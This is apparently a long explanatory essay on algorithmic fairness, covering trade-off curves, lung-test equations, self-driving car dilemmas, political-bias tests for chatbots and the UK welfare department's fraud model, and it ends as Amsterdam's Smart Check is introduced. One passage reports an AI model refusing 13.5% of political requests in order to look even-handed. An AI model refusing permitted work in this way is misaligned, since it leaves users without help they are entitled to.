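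Whether a model is Pareto optimal depends on the objectives chosen. If the tax office's objectives are overall accuracy and a small gap between groups, a model that levels down can be Pareto optimal because its smaller gap counts in its favour. If the objectives are instead fewer wrong flags in group A and fewer wrong flags in group B, the original model, with rates of 30% and 7.5%, dominates one with 30% in both groups. Champion notes that methods which treat each group's results as separate objectives can guard against unnecessary harm, though some of these methods do not guarantee a Pareto optimal result.

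### What the trade-off curve leaves out

Developers often plot accuracy against a measure of fairness and ask a manager to pick a point on the curve. Fazelpour argues this is misleading, because the curve describes the model on its own, and people care about what happens when someone uses it. The model may also be predicting the wrong outcome, as it was in the hospital. In that case, developers who find a steep trade-off should question the label before giving up any fairness.

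The curve also leaves out the people who use the model. Suppose one model is right for 90% of patients, but is too complicated for doctors to check, so they always follow it. A simpler model is right for 87%, and doctors can see enough of its reasoning to catch a third of its mistakes. If they don't overrule it when it is right, their decisions will be right about 91% of the time, which is better than with the more accurate model. Staff may also make the results more or less fair by offsetting a model's bias or adding to it. And several components that each pass a fairness test can fail it when combined.

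The effects of a correction can also change over time. Giving more loans to a disadvantaged group may close a gap in approvals this year, but Fazelpour warns that people who can't repay will damage their credit records and find it harder to borrow later. Other corrections make things worse at first and help only later. A very uniform team may work less well when it first becomes more diverse, then do better as it grows more diverse still. Narayanan similarly complains that an algorithm's statistics have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people.

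This undermines a defence that a company might offer in a discrimination case, that its curve proves a fairer tool would hurt the business. The curve can prove only that a fairer model would predict the chosen outcome less well, though it is still useful for finding models that are both less accurate and less fair than an alternative. Fazelpour does not claim that difficult choices disappear. For example, letting more people challenge a decision may improve it but also delay it. Most of the examples show only what could happen, so an owner who relies on one should run a trial with real staff.

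### Who gains from race-neutral lung tests

Lung function tests show how a correction can leave accuracy almost unchanged and still affect millions of people. A patient blows into a device called a spirometer, and software compares the result with the value predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations also used race, and predicted lower values for Black patients. Suppose a Black man blows out 3.0 litres in the first second. If an older equation predicts 3.4 litres, he is at 88% of normal. If an equation without race predicts 3.8 litres, he is at 79%, which is more likely to count as a sign of disease. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended equations that do not use race.

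In *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Tests* (2024), James Diao and colleagues compared the old and new equations using data on about 369,000 people. The equations predicted symptoms, new illness and death about equally well. But the researchers estimated that switching to the new equations would increase one kind of diagnosed lung impairment by 141% among Black Americans and reduce it by 69% among white Americans. Disability payments to Black veterans could rise by more than $1 billion a year, while payments to white veterans could fall by $0.5 billion.

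A diagnosis can help or harm a patient. A Black patient whose result counts as abnormal after a correction may get earlier treatment, more compensation or a higher place on the transplant waiting list. But a Black firefighter with the same result could lose a job, and a surgeon could decide that a Black patient with lung cancer is too weak for an operation. White patients face the opposite changes, so some lose compensation and others become eligible for work or surgery.

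Neither equation is better for everyone in either group, and their similar accuracy gives little help in choosing between them. Hospitals and employers can reduce the losses by changing how they use the result. A surgeon could order an exercise test before refusing to operate, and a fire service could test whether an applicant can climb stairs in full equipment.

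## When people's values differ: what can be settled and who decides

Suppose a self-driving car's brakes fail, and it can either hit two pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its only passenger. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London use choices like this to show that people with different moral standards can disagree about whether a system is biased at all. Some people think every life counts equally, so the car should cause as few deaths as possible. By that standard, a car that protects its passenger is morally biased. Others think a car may give its passengers special weight, and by their standard it is working properly, so whatever the designers choose, somebody will think the car is biased.

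Favouring passengers might even save lives. Danks and London imagine that people will trust self-driving cars only if the cars favour their passengers. If the cars are much safer than human drivers, there may then be an obligation to accept the bias so that more people use them.

Whether this argument works depends on how people would respond to each car. Suppose human drivers cause 10,000 deaths a year in some country. Over the same distance, impartial self-driving cars would cause 80% fewer deaths, and cars that favour passengers would cause 78% fewer. These figures are invented, as are the shares of driving in the table:

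| Type of self-driving car | Share of driving that switches to it | Total road deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 20% | 8,400 |
| Favours passengers | 60% | 5,320 |
| Impartial | 60% | 5,200 |

Favouring passengers saves 3,080 lives a year if most people refuse to use the impartial car, but leads to 120 more deaths a year if people would use either car equally.

Some evidence suggests that people would resist an impartial car. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes surveys in which people, as citizens, wanted cars to save as many lives as possible but, as consumers, wanted cars that put passengers first. The surveys don't show that cars must favour passengers to win people's trust. Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco by 2024. Records of who uses such taxis, and why others don't, would be better evidence than answers about an imaginary purchase.

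### Separating facts from values

One way to find out how much of a dispute is about facts is to ask each side to suppose that the other is right about them. Someone who would favour passengers only to win people's trust should change their mind on learning that people would use either car. Someone who thinks a manufacturer owes more to its customers than to strangers would not. The same test works for other disputes:

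| Dispute | Evidence that could help | What could still divide people |
|---|---|---|
| A car favours its passengers | How many people would use each type of car | Whether a manufacturer owes more to customers than to bystanders |
| A court's risk tool flags one group more often | Whether arrest records reflect offending or policing | How many wrongful detentions are too many to prevent one crime |
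| A bank refuses a poorer minority more often | How many of the people it refused would have repaid | Whether a bank must help to repair an injustice it did not cause |

Judgments that sound purely moral can also depend on beliefs about facts. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate the fairness of imaginary systems for detecting cancer. In one question, a model trained only on patients of Race A was 88% accurate, and one trained only on patients of Race B was 78% accurate. The hospital had three times as much data for Race A. Participants then rated three possible final systems from 1 to 7:

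- 88% accuracy for both groups.
- 83% accuracy for both groups.
- 88% accuracy for Race A and 78% for Race B.

Across 28 questions, Tong and colleagues varied the accuracy of the separate models and the amount of data. Participants preferred equal results when the separate models were equally accurate, or when they did not know the models' accuracy. When the models differed in accuracy, participants tended to regard a system that kept the difference as fairer. The researchers conclude that people judge a gap partly by what they think caused it.

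It is hard to see why anyone would call the third system fairer than the first, which is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Participants may have thought that 88% was unrealistic for Race B. The paper's abstract also suggests that unequal data made people more willing to keep a gap, but its introduction suggests the opposite. The researchers recruited through a university's computing department, graduate residences and data science groups, so the results may not apply to the public.

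### Several values and no common scale

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, describe a court choosing between three tools that predict whether defendants would be dangerous if released before trial:

| Tool | Accuracy | Errors | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fairly high | Overstates risk more often for Black and male defendants | Less |
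| B | Slightly lower | Equal by race and sex | Less |
| C | As high as A | As equal as B | More, including sensitive data |

Tool C does better than A on equality and slightly better than B on accuracy, but it protects privacy less than either. If the judges think each gain justifies the loss of privacy, they should choose C, and they don't have to weigh accuracy against equality. Otherwise they have to decide how much each of these values matters.

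The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought such conflicts were a permanent part of moral life. His view, value pluralism, is that there are several basic values, such as liberty and equality, that can conflict and can't be ranked on a single scale. If the court chooses B to protect privacy, it loses some accuracy, and that loss is real even if B was the right choice.

Another philosopher, Joseph Raz, called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Suppose the judges can't rank tools B and C. If the two were equal, any small improvement to C, such as deleting the data a day sooner, would make C better. If the judges still can't rank them after that improvement, B and C were not equal before it.

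Ruth Chang thinks such options can be compared and may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Options that involve very different values can also be easy to rank in extreme cases. A tool that asks defendants one extra harmless question and prevents hundreds of wrongful detentions is better than a tool that does neither, even though privacy and liberty are different values.

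People can reasonably disagree even if only one ranking is correct. John Rawls argued that careful people of good will can reach different moral conclusions because the evidence is complex, concepts are vague in borderline cases, and people's experiences affect how they weigh considerations. Two judges could disagree about B and C for these reasons without either being selfish or making an obvious mistake.

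Some verdicts are still better than others. If a vendor offered a fourth tool that was worse than B on all three values, the judges could reject it without agreeing on how to rank the values. They could also reject an argument for A that relied on false figures or gave no weight to the interests of Black defendants. If the court chose B because equal errors mattered most, it would need a good reason to ignore unequal errors in the next tool it bought.

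### Forty million decisions about imaginary crashes

The largest study of disagreement about self-driving cars is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a car should spare. It collected about 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, according to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026).

*SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models can imitate people's answers, reproduces one of the questions. If the car stays on course, it kills a woman, a boy and a girl on a pedestrian crossing. If it swerves, it kills a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman inside the car. Someone who chooses to swerve might care about pedestrians more than passengers, or about children more than old people, and one answer doesn't show which. The original study therefore varied the characters over many questions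 and estimated each preference separately.

*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) lists nine of these preferences, including pedestrians over passengers, more people over fewer, and people of higher social status over people of lower status. It measures each as a difference between two probabilities. If people spare young characters 70% of the time and elderly ones 40% of the time in otherwise comparable cases, their preference for the young is 30 percentage points.

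Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that people in their study generally preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also found three broad clusters of countries, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young, for example, was weaker in the Eastern cluster.

Comparisons between countries can make these differences look larger than they are. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots* uses scores for 117 countries that set the weakest preference to 0 and the strongest to 1. If the preference for saving more people ranged from 40 points in the lowest country to 60 in the highest, the lowest country would score 0 even though its people still clearly preferred to save more lives.

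Another limit of the study is that its participants were volunteers who found the website, not a representative sample of each country. The website also made them choose one group or the other. Bigman and Gray objected in 2020 that when people could treat both groups equally, most did so for differences such as sex and social status. A small preference in a forced choice may therefore come from people who would rather the car ignored the difference.

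Popularity does not justify a preference. If most people wanted cars to spare executives before cleaners, a regulator would still have good reason to refuse. The answers are more useful for predicting which rules people will resist and whether a rule that seems obvious in one country would seem strange in another.

These preferences may not transfer well to other decisions either. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots* adapts them into tests for robots that must choose whom to help when they can't help everyone. Someone who would save three strangers rather than one in a crash might still expect a care robot to finish helping the person who asked first.

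### What people think a fair algorithm is

Surveys about real uses of algorithms also show that the preferred measure of fairness depends on the decision. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, summarise the earlier findings:

| Decision | What participants preferred |
|---|---|
| Granting loans | Taking account of how likely each applicant is to repay |
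| Predicting child maltreatment | Equal true positive and false positive rates |
| Granting bail | Equal false positive rates |

Lima and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,193 Americans, one about hiring and one about bail. Each participant read about an algorithm that treated groups equally, favoured historically marginalised groups, favoured historically privileged ones, or had no stated preference. Some participants also read that the hiring or bail system had long been unjust.

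In both experiments, people gave the highest ratings to the algorithm that treated groups equally, and on average they disliked the one that favoured privileged groups. They disagreed about the one that favoured marginalised groups. In the hiring experiment, participants who were more liberal trusted and supported it more. In the bail experiment, opinions divided most clearly by race, with participants who were not White rating it as fairer than White participants did.

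The agreement was much stronger than the disagreement. In the hiring experiment, the type of algorithm accounted for about 19% of the variation in fairness ratings once other factors were set aside. Differences in that effect across political views accounted for only about 2%. But small average differences can still matter if a court has to choose one policy for everybody.

Part of the disagreement may be about who has suffered injustice. When the researchers asked participants to name marginalised groups in their country, liberals were more likely to mention racial minorities and women. In the bail experiment, White participants were less likely than others to mention racial minorities. Reading that the system was unjust made no significant difference to anyone's ratings. Facts might still help, because the text did not name any groups and so could not correct a participant's mistaken belief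 about which ones had suffered.

Most of this research comes from Western countries. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) aims to fill this gap with a survey in Bangladesh, conducted in Bengali and English. The participants, mainly university students, worried about biased results and wanted control over the systems they used. Those concerns would be familiar in Europe or America, but a survey mainly of students in one country can't show how much the wider populations differ.

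### A chatbot with no agreed neutral point

Political slant in chatbots is a harder case, because people don't agree on what an unbiased answer would be. A chatbot could give both sides of a dispute equal space, give each argument the weight the evidence supports, or reflect the range of public opinion. These standards conflict whenever the evidence is one-sided or a well-supported view is unpopular. A position that counts as moderate in one country may also count as radical in another.

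OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions that covers 100 topics from five political angles each. For example, one question about the American border is neutral, and another calls migration an invasion. A language model then scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as its own, covering one side unevenly, and refusing to answer without good reason.

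OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than its earlier models. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Those answers may have been slightly biased, or the scoring may have been too strict, and the test can't show which.

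OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. The choice of denominator matters here too, because most answers have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a thousand were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean 10% of the political answers were biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses a different standard. Its test has 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as requests for essays defending Democratic and Republican health policies. A model does well if it helps both sides with similar depth, effort and evidence. A model could therefore pass by writing two equally one-sided essays.

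Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's two models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic tested its own models with their usual standing instructions, which tell them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any.

Graders did not always agree about what even-handedness meant. One of Anthropic's models graded the answers, and GPT-5 agreed with it on about 92% of the pairs it checked. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Models may agree more often because they are more consistent, but they could also share mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes approved pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

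A model can also treat both sides equally by helping neither, which is a kind of levelling down. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, scored 94.5% for even-handedness but refused 13.5% of the requests, about equally often for each side. The earlier Opus 4.6 refused 4.0%.

Scores may also go out of date as politics changes. Kulp (2025) describes a study in which MIT researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 questions about the 2024 American election almost every day, and collected more than 16 million answers. The traits the models associated with each candidate shifted during the campaign. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) restates the company's aim of politically neutral answers and refers to its 2025 test, but gives no new scores.

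Tests like these can show whether a model treats requests from two American parties alike, but not whether it should, or whether these are the right two sides to compare. Anthropic accepts that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Developers could avoid some arguments by claiming only what they measured, such as "equal help for requests from either party", instead of calling a model unbiased.

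### Demands that everyone could accept

When people still disagree about values, someone has to decide. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* proposes that regulators and campaigners should call an algorithm biased only when no reasonable person could disagree. This rule is meant to stop people with power from imposing contested demands on others. A chief executive who decides not to release the company's own algorithm does not need to meet this standard, because that decision imposes nothing on anyone else.

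Under the paper's strict standard, a disagreement is reasonable only if both people have equally good evidence and adequate moral motives, and still disagree after reasoning without mistakes. Some vaccine mandates, for example, are not open to reasonable disagreement, because even someone who values liberty above almost everything can't defend exposing others to a serious risk.

If reasonable theories of justice conflict, the least demanding one prevails. This is often, but not always, a libertarian or classical liberal theory. For example, libertarians who consider taxation unjust would object to any inequality in how a government distributes tax money, so a theory that requires only a decent minimum would be less demanding.

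An unjust result is also not enough to make an algorithmic bias a problem, because the people using the algorithm must have neglected a responsibility too. The paper compares this with Taylor Swift's ticket sales, which may widen inequalities that already favour white and conventionally attractive performers, although it is implausible that she does anything wrong by selling tickets.

This approach protects people from having to obey someone else's contested moral theory, but it favours whatever system is already in use. Suppose half the reasonable people in a county want the court to use tool A and the other half want tool B. Neither side may demand a change, so the court keeps whichever one it happened to buy.

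A defender of the principle could reply that leaving an organisation alone imposes nothing on it. This is a fairly good reply for a private company whose customers can go elsewhere. It fails for the court, because a court that detains people based on a score is already using public power. The court must justify keeping its tool as well as replacing it, and if reasonable people reject both tools, the principle gives no basis for choosing between them.

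The self-driving car raises a similar problem, because letting manufacturers favour passengers demands the least of manufacturers but the most of pedestrians, who face extra danger from a car they did not choose. Officials would also have to judge whose disagreement was reasonable, since nobody can observe what two people would think after reasoning perfectly. The principle is therefore most useful as a warning against presenting a contested value as an established fault.

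### Trade-offs that are fair enough

Bambauer and Zarsky give developers more freedom. They complain that governments ask for accuracy, privacy, transparency and freedom from bias without ranking them, then criticise companies for whichever one they gave up. For example, in a 2022 document, the White House said a lender's system discriminated because it charged a graduate of a historically Black university more to refinance a student loan. The claim was based on a test of only three fictional graduates, whose universities differed in their students' test scores and later earnings. The White House did not explain whether the lender should ignore an applicant's university even if that made its predictions worse.

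Bambauer and Zarsky propose that almost any conscientious and well-considered trade-off should count as "fair enough" unless the law ranks the values. But the system must not have any fault that its owner could fix without making something else significantly worse. The hospital tool that predicted spending instead of illness would probably fail this test.

Their list of possible faults goes beyond gaps between groups. An American credit card company lowered some customers' limits because they had used their cards at places such as pawn shops and billiard halls, which seems a trivial reason for a large penalty. Credit scores can also favor people who know how scoring works. Better-educated Americans are more likely to know that having several credit cards and paying them off regularly can raise a score.

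Bambauer and Zarsky want decision-makers to ask, before making any of these trade-offs, whether they should sort people at all. A lottery or a queue may be better if the available measures of merit or need are poor. For the sake of equality, a government can also forbid sorting, as American law does by barring health insurers from charging people more for existing illnesses.

"Fair enough" is a sensible standard for deciding whether a developer deserves blame, because critics who apply it won't condemn a system for a fault that nobody could remove without creating another. It is less convincing as an answer to who should decide, because it leaves the choice to people who may bear little of the harm. A vendor could choose tool A after careful thought, but the Black defendants whose risk the tool overstated would have had no say.

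It is easy to choose the cheapest option and then write careful reasons for it. Bambauer and Zarsky want regulators to tolerate different trade-offs so that companies can experiment and learn. That makes sense for film recommendations, but it is harder to accept if two neighbouring courts would decide the same defendant's case differently.

### Legislatures, panels and affected people

A legislature has more authority than a vendor to rank values for everyone, and voters can replace its members. But Bambauer and Zarsky doubt that legislators will do it, because any explicit trade-off will anger somebody. They note that the EU's AI Act runs to 144 pages and requires privacy, accuracy and protection against bias without specifying which takes priority.

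Majority rule can also leave a minority with little protection. In Lima and colleagues' bail experiment, White participants and other participants disagreed about an algorithm that favoured marginalised groups. If one of those groups of participants is always the majority, it can win every vote on such algorithms, even when the other group suffers most of the mistakes.

A panel can examine a trade-off more closely than a parliament usually does, and its answer can become law. In 2017, an expert commission appointed by the German government concluded that self-driving cars must not choose between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex. This differs from the preference of participants in the later Moral Machine experiment, who favored saving the young. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving bans weighing lives by personal characteristics.

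The commission also concluded that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice others who have no part in it, which counts against cars that protect their passengers at the expense of bystanders. Parliament adopted this conclusion less clearly than the commission's other one, because the law does not expressly settle whether being a passenger is a personal characteristic.

Ordinary citizens can do similar work. In 2019, two British citizens' juries with a total of 36 members considered whether AI systems should be more accurate or better at explaining their decisions. After several days of evidence and discussion, the jurors favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight. The British data protection regulator, which had helped commission the juries, followed them the next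 year by publishing guidance that made the right explanation depend on the context, but organisations don't have to obey it.

A jury of this size can't measure public opinion precisely. If 24 of 36 jurors supported a view, the share of the public that would support it after the same discussion could plausibly be between about 50% and 80%. Officials can learn more from the jurors' reasons than from their votes, because the reasons can show which considerations people still find important once they understand the choice.

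People whom a system affects directly may know about harms that neither experts nor a random sample of people would notice. For example, a defendant can explain that they lost a job after only two nights in jail. But bail decisions also affect future victims of crime, who can't be consulted because nobody knows who they are.

For a public system with serious consequences, it makes sense to divide the decision. The legislature can set limits that no trade-off may cross, and affected people and a citizens' panel can examine the remaining options. A named official can then choose one and answer for the choice in public. For a low-stakes private product, the company can reasonably decide for itself if it obeys the law and tells customers which standard it used.

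### What to write down

Bambauer and Zarsky advise developers to record why they made or kept each design choice. A good record should also make it possible for someone who disagrees to find the exact point of disagreement. If the court chose tool B, its record might look like this, with invented details:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and authority | The chief judge adopts tool B under the state's law on pretrial release |
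| Alternatives | Tools A and C, and decisions by judges without a tool |
| Agreed facts | Tool B makes 20 more mistakes per 1,000 defendants than tool C |
| Disputed facts | How far arrest records overstate offending by Black defendants |
| Choice of values | Privacy outweighs the extra accuracy because tool C also needs data about defendants' relatives |
| Who loses | Defendants whom B would wrongly rate as dangerous but C would not, and victims of crimes that only C would have predicted |
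| Main objection | Public defenders say that wrongful detention is worse than disclosing the data |
| Reasons to reconsider | Tool C no longer needs relatives' data, or tool B makes more mistakes than expected |
| Review | After one year, by someone who did not choose the tool |

The court should write most of this before it announces its choice, and publish as much as it can without revealing personal data. It should also let the public defenders check that the record states their objection fairly. If the vendor later removed relatives' data from tool C, the defenders could ask the court to reconsider without first persuading the judges to value privacy less.

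## Two welfare fraud models judged: one kept, one abandoned

Few public bodies publish as full a record as the one suggested for the court, but Britain's welfare department and the city of Amsterdam have each disclosed enough about a fraud model for outsiders to check their reasoning. Both models flagged foreign nationals more often than citizens. The department kept its model, and Amsterdam dropped its model after a pilot.

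### The British model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who need money before their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, averaging about £570. It has good reason to check them, because fraudsters made an estimated 100,000 false claims worth £98 million to £147 million in the first 18 months of online applications, according to Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026).

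DWP has used a machine-learning model to score these requests since May 2022. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), if a score is above a threshold, DWP pauses the payment and a caseworker decides whether to approve it. Caseworkers don't know which requests the model has referred, because they also receive a random selection. Age is the only legally protected trait the model uses, and DWP includes it because it can affect the size of an advance.

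In July 2025 the department published a fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). It compares how often the model referred each group with how often those referrals were right, meaning that a caseworker refused the advance. Each figure is a ratio to a comparison group:

| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Referrals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
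| Ages 16–24 | Ages 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Ages 25–34 | Ages 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Ages 45–54 | Ages 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Ages 55–65 | Ages 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Ages 66 and over | Ages 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one with a ratio of 0.97. DWP used a version of the four-fifths rule, calling a ratio "notable" if it was below 0.80 or above 1.25.

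People aged 66 and over made only 0.1% of the requests, since most people of that age can't claim Universal Credit, so the figure of 49.24 is less alarming than it looks. The figure also implies that the model refers at most about 2% of people aged 35 to 44, because it can't refer more than 100% of the oldest group.

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. Its main reasons were that a person makes every decision, legitimate claimants typically wait only one day longer, the model finds fraud about three times as well as random checks, and DWP would retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

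### Where the department's reasoning fails

DWP treats a result as good when its two ratios are "consistent", which in practice means both are above 1 or both are below 1. Couples pass this test with 0.83 and 0.24. These figures mean the model referred couples almost as often as single claimants, but its referrals of couples were right only about a quarter as often. If 20% of the referrals of single claimants were right, only 4.8% of the referrals of couples would be, and caseworkers would clear about 95 of every 100 couples referred, compared with 80 of every 100 single claimants.

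The test is meant to show whether the model refers each group in line with the amount of fraud in it. Multiplying the two ratios gives the amount of fraud found per request. For couples that is 0.83 × 0.24, or about a fifth of the figure for single claimants, yet the model referred couples 83% as often, which is far out of line with that. The same calculation gives a fifth for people who reported an illness, although the model referred them 37% as often as others. DWP called both of these results good but called the result for ages 55 to 65 inconsistent. Yet referrals in that age group were more reliable, relative to the comparison group, than referrals of couples or people with an illness. Ratios of 1.01 and 0.99 would also count as inconsistent under this test.

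DWP contradicts itself about non-UK nationals. It reports in its results that their referrals were right about as often as those of UK nationals, which fits the ratio of 0.97, but its final assessment lists them among the groups whose referrals were less likely to be right. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, described them as "over-referred". Whether they were depends on the standard. They were not over-referred judged by precision, because a flag was about equally good evidence about both groups. But honest non-UK applicants still faced many more unnecessary checks than honest UK applicants, a difference that precision doesn't measure.

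DWP also wrongly states that nationality is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act 2010. Section 9 defines race to include nationality, so the gap could support a claim of indirect race discrimination. The department would have to show that the model was a proportionate means of preventing fraud. It might succeed, but it should not have treated the result as background information about an unprotected trait. Age is also protected, although British law allows different treatment by age when it is proportionate.

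### Caseworkers' decisions as the truth

All these precision figures count every refused advance as a case of fraud. Suppose the model refers 1,000 foreign nationals and 1,000 other claimants, and caseworkers refuse 200 in each group. The referrals look equally accurate. But if 40 of the refused foreign nationals, and none of the others, were honest people who couldn't find the right documents in time, only 160 of the foreign nationals' referrals were correct, and the true ratio of the two precision figures is 0.80 instead of 1.

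Hiding the source of a referral stops caseworkers from trusting the model too much, but they can still read the claim and be more suspicious of some claimants than others. According to the National Audit Office, DWP feeds their decisions back into the model, so retraining could make the model repeat caseworkers' mistakes. DWP could check for these mistakes by having different caseworkers review a sample of refusals without seeing the applicant's nationality.

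Age was the only one of nine protected traits that DWP measured. Universal Credit claimants can choose whether to answer questions about traits such as ethnicity, and DWP uses the answers only if at least 70% of people respond. Too few of the people referred by the model did. The 70% rule is sensible because people who answer may differ from people who don't, but missing data can't support a finding of minimal concern about race, sex or disability. DWP could survey a random sample of claimants and follow up those who don't reply, so Amnesty International, quoted by Trendall, went too far in arguing that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

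### The delay and the savings

The short delay is a better argument for the model. Approved requests that the model had flagged took a median of one day, while requests that no fraud check had flagged took less than a day. For most people that is a small burden, though a day can matter to someone with no money for food. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and it leaves out honest people whom caseworkers refused. The National Audit Office adds that people referred for review have to find and send more evidence, which takes effort even when the money arrives soon.

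DWP calculated that the model was 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random sample. It says the sample combined low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample had been high-risk, the ratio could not have been above 2, so DWP presumably sampled both kinds at the same rate.

A high ratio can still mean that most referrals are wrong. DWP's highest estimate of fraud and error in advances is £60 million out of £0.8 billion, or 7.5%. If random checks found fraud in 7.5% of requests, about 22% of the model's referrals would be right, and the rest would be of honest people. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), a letter from Schofield, the department's most senior official, reported that caseworkers had refused about 7,000 requests flagged by the model in three years. At that rate, they would also have checked about 25,000 honest people, and more if fraud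 is rarer than 7.5%.

The refusals saved little money. The National Audit Office puts the savings at £4.4 million over three years and reports that DWP does not know what the model cost. DWP says the model helped cut estimated advances fraud by more than half. But Schofield attributes most of that fall to the department's other controls, and the size of the fall is uncertain because the estimated ranges, £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024–25, overlap.

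DWP could have made a stronger argument from the figure of 2.9, which means that it would have to check 2.9 times as many people to catch as much fraud with random checks. Suppose the model refers 10 of every 1,000 UK nationals and 22.7 of every 1,000 non-UK nationals, and a fifth of all requests come from non-UK nationals. The model then refers about 12.5 people per 1,000 overall. Random checks would have to cover about 36 per 1,000 in both groups, so non-UK nationals would face more checks than they do now. This is true whatever their share of requests, because 2.9 is greater than 2.27, the ratio between the two groups' referral rates. It is also true for people aged 55 to 65, but not for those over 66.

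The model also replaced a more burdensome process. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025 with the same title as the assessment, all claimants used to attend a face-to-face appointment before getting an advance. Compared with that, the model spares nearly everyone. But these comparisons assume that caseworkers' decisions are right and that catching the fraud is worth the burden on claimants. They also don't justify the gap if a retrained model could catch as much fraud with a smaller gap.

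### Critics and regulators

Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports the legal charity's allegation that the model discriminated against older people, people with disabilities and people of certain nationalities. The allegation predates the 2025 assessment, whose results support it for older people and, by some measures, for foreign nationals, but not for people with disabilities. People who reported an illness were much less likely than others to be referred, although illness and disability are not the same in law.

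Caroline Selman, a researcher at the charity, also questioned whether the model is proportionate, given its small savings. Trendall adds that the refusals amount to less than 0.2% of all requests. That low percentage is weak evidence against the model, since a model that targets a rare kind of fraud should lead to few refusals. A better reason for doubt is that the model's cost is unknown, so nobody can tell whether it has saved more than it cost.

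Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* calls for DWP to stop using any tool that has an unexplained bias. But if DWP went back to face-to-face appointments for everyone, foreign nationals could face more checks than they do now. The group's demand for more openness is easier to accept. DWP withheld information in 17 fields of its transparency record, saying it could help fraudsters. That is a plausible reason to hide which details of a claim raise its score, but not to hide how often the model refers each group or how often it is wrong.

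The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who live in Britain under the Brexit agreements, also examined the model. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the authority closed the matter on 6 August 2026 without further action. It relied partly on classified information showing that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That rules out direct use of nationality as the cause of the 2.27 ratio, but other details of a claim can act as proxies for nationality. The authority also concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. DWP's published figures can't confirm this because they combine EU citizens with everyone else from abroad.

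Parliament has kept asking about the model. On 10 July 2026, DWP wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the committee published the letter on 3 September (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). In October, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, and what the rates were for each protected trait. DWP replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This may be literally true, because the advances model refers claims to caseworkers for review, but the reply gave no rates for any group.

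The department is now testing another model, which would select existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Staff would still make the decisions. But according to the National Audit Office, people under this kind of review have two weeks to send evidence and can have their payments suspended if they miss the deadline. A disparity that is tolerable when a review delays most people by a day could be much more serious when a review can lead to suspended payments.

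### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker decided whether to send the application to investigators, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped a model could choose applications better, so that investigators would check fewer people and find more real errors.

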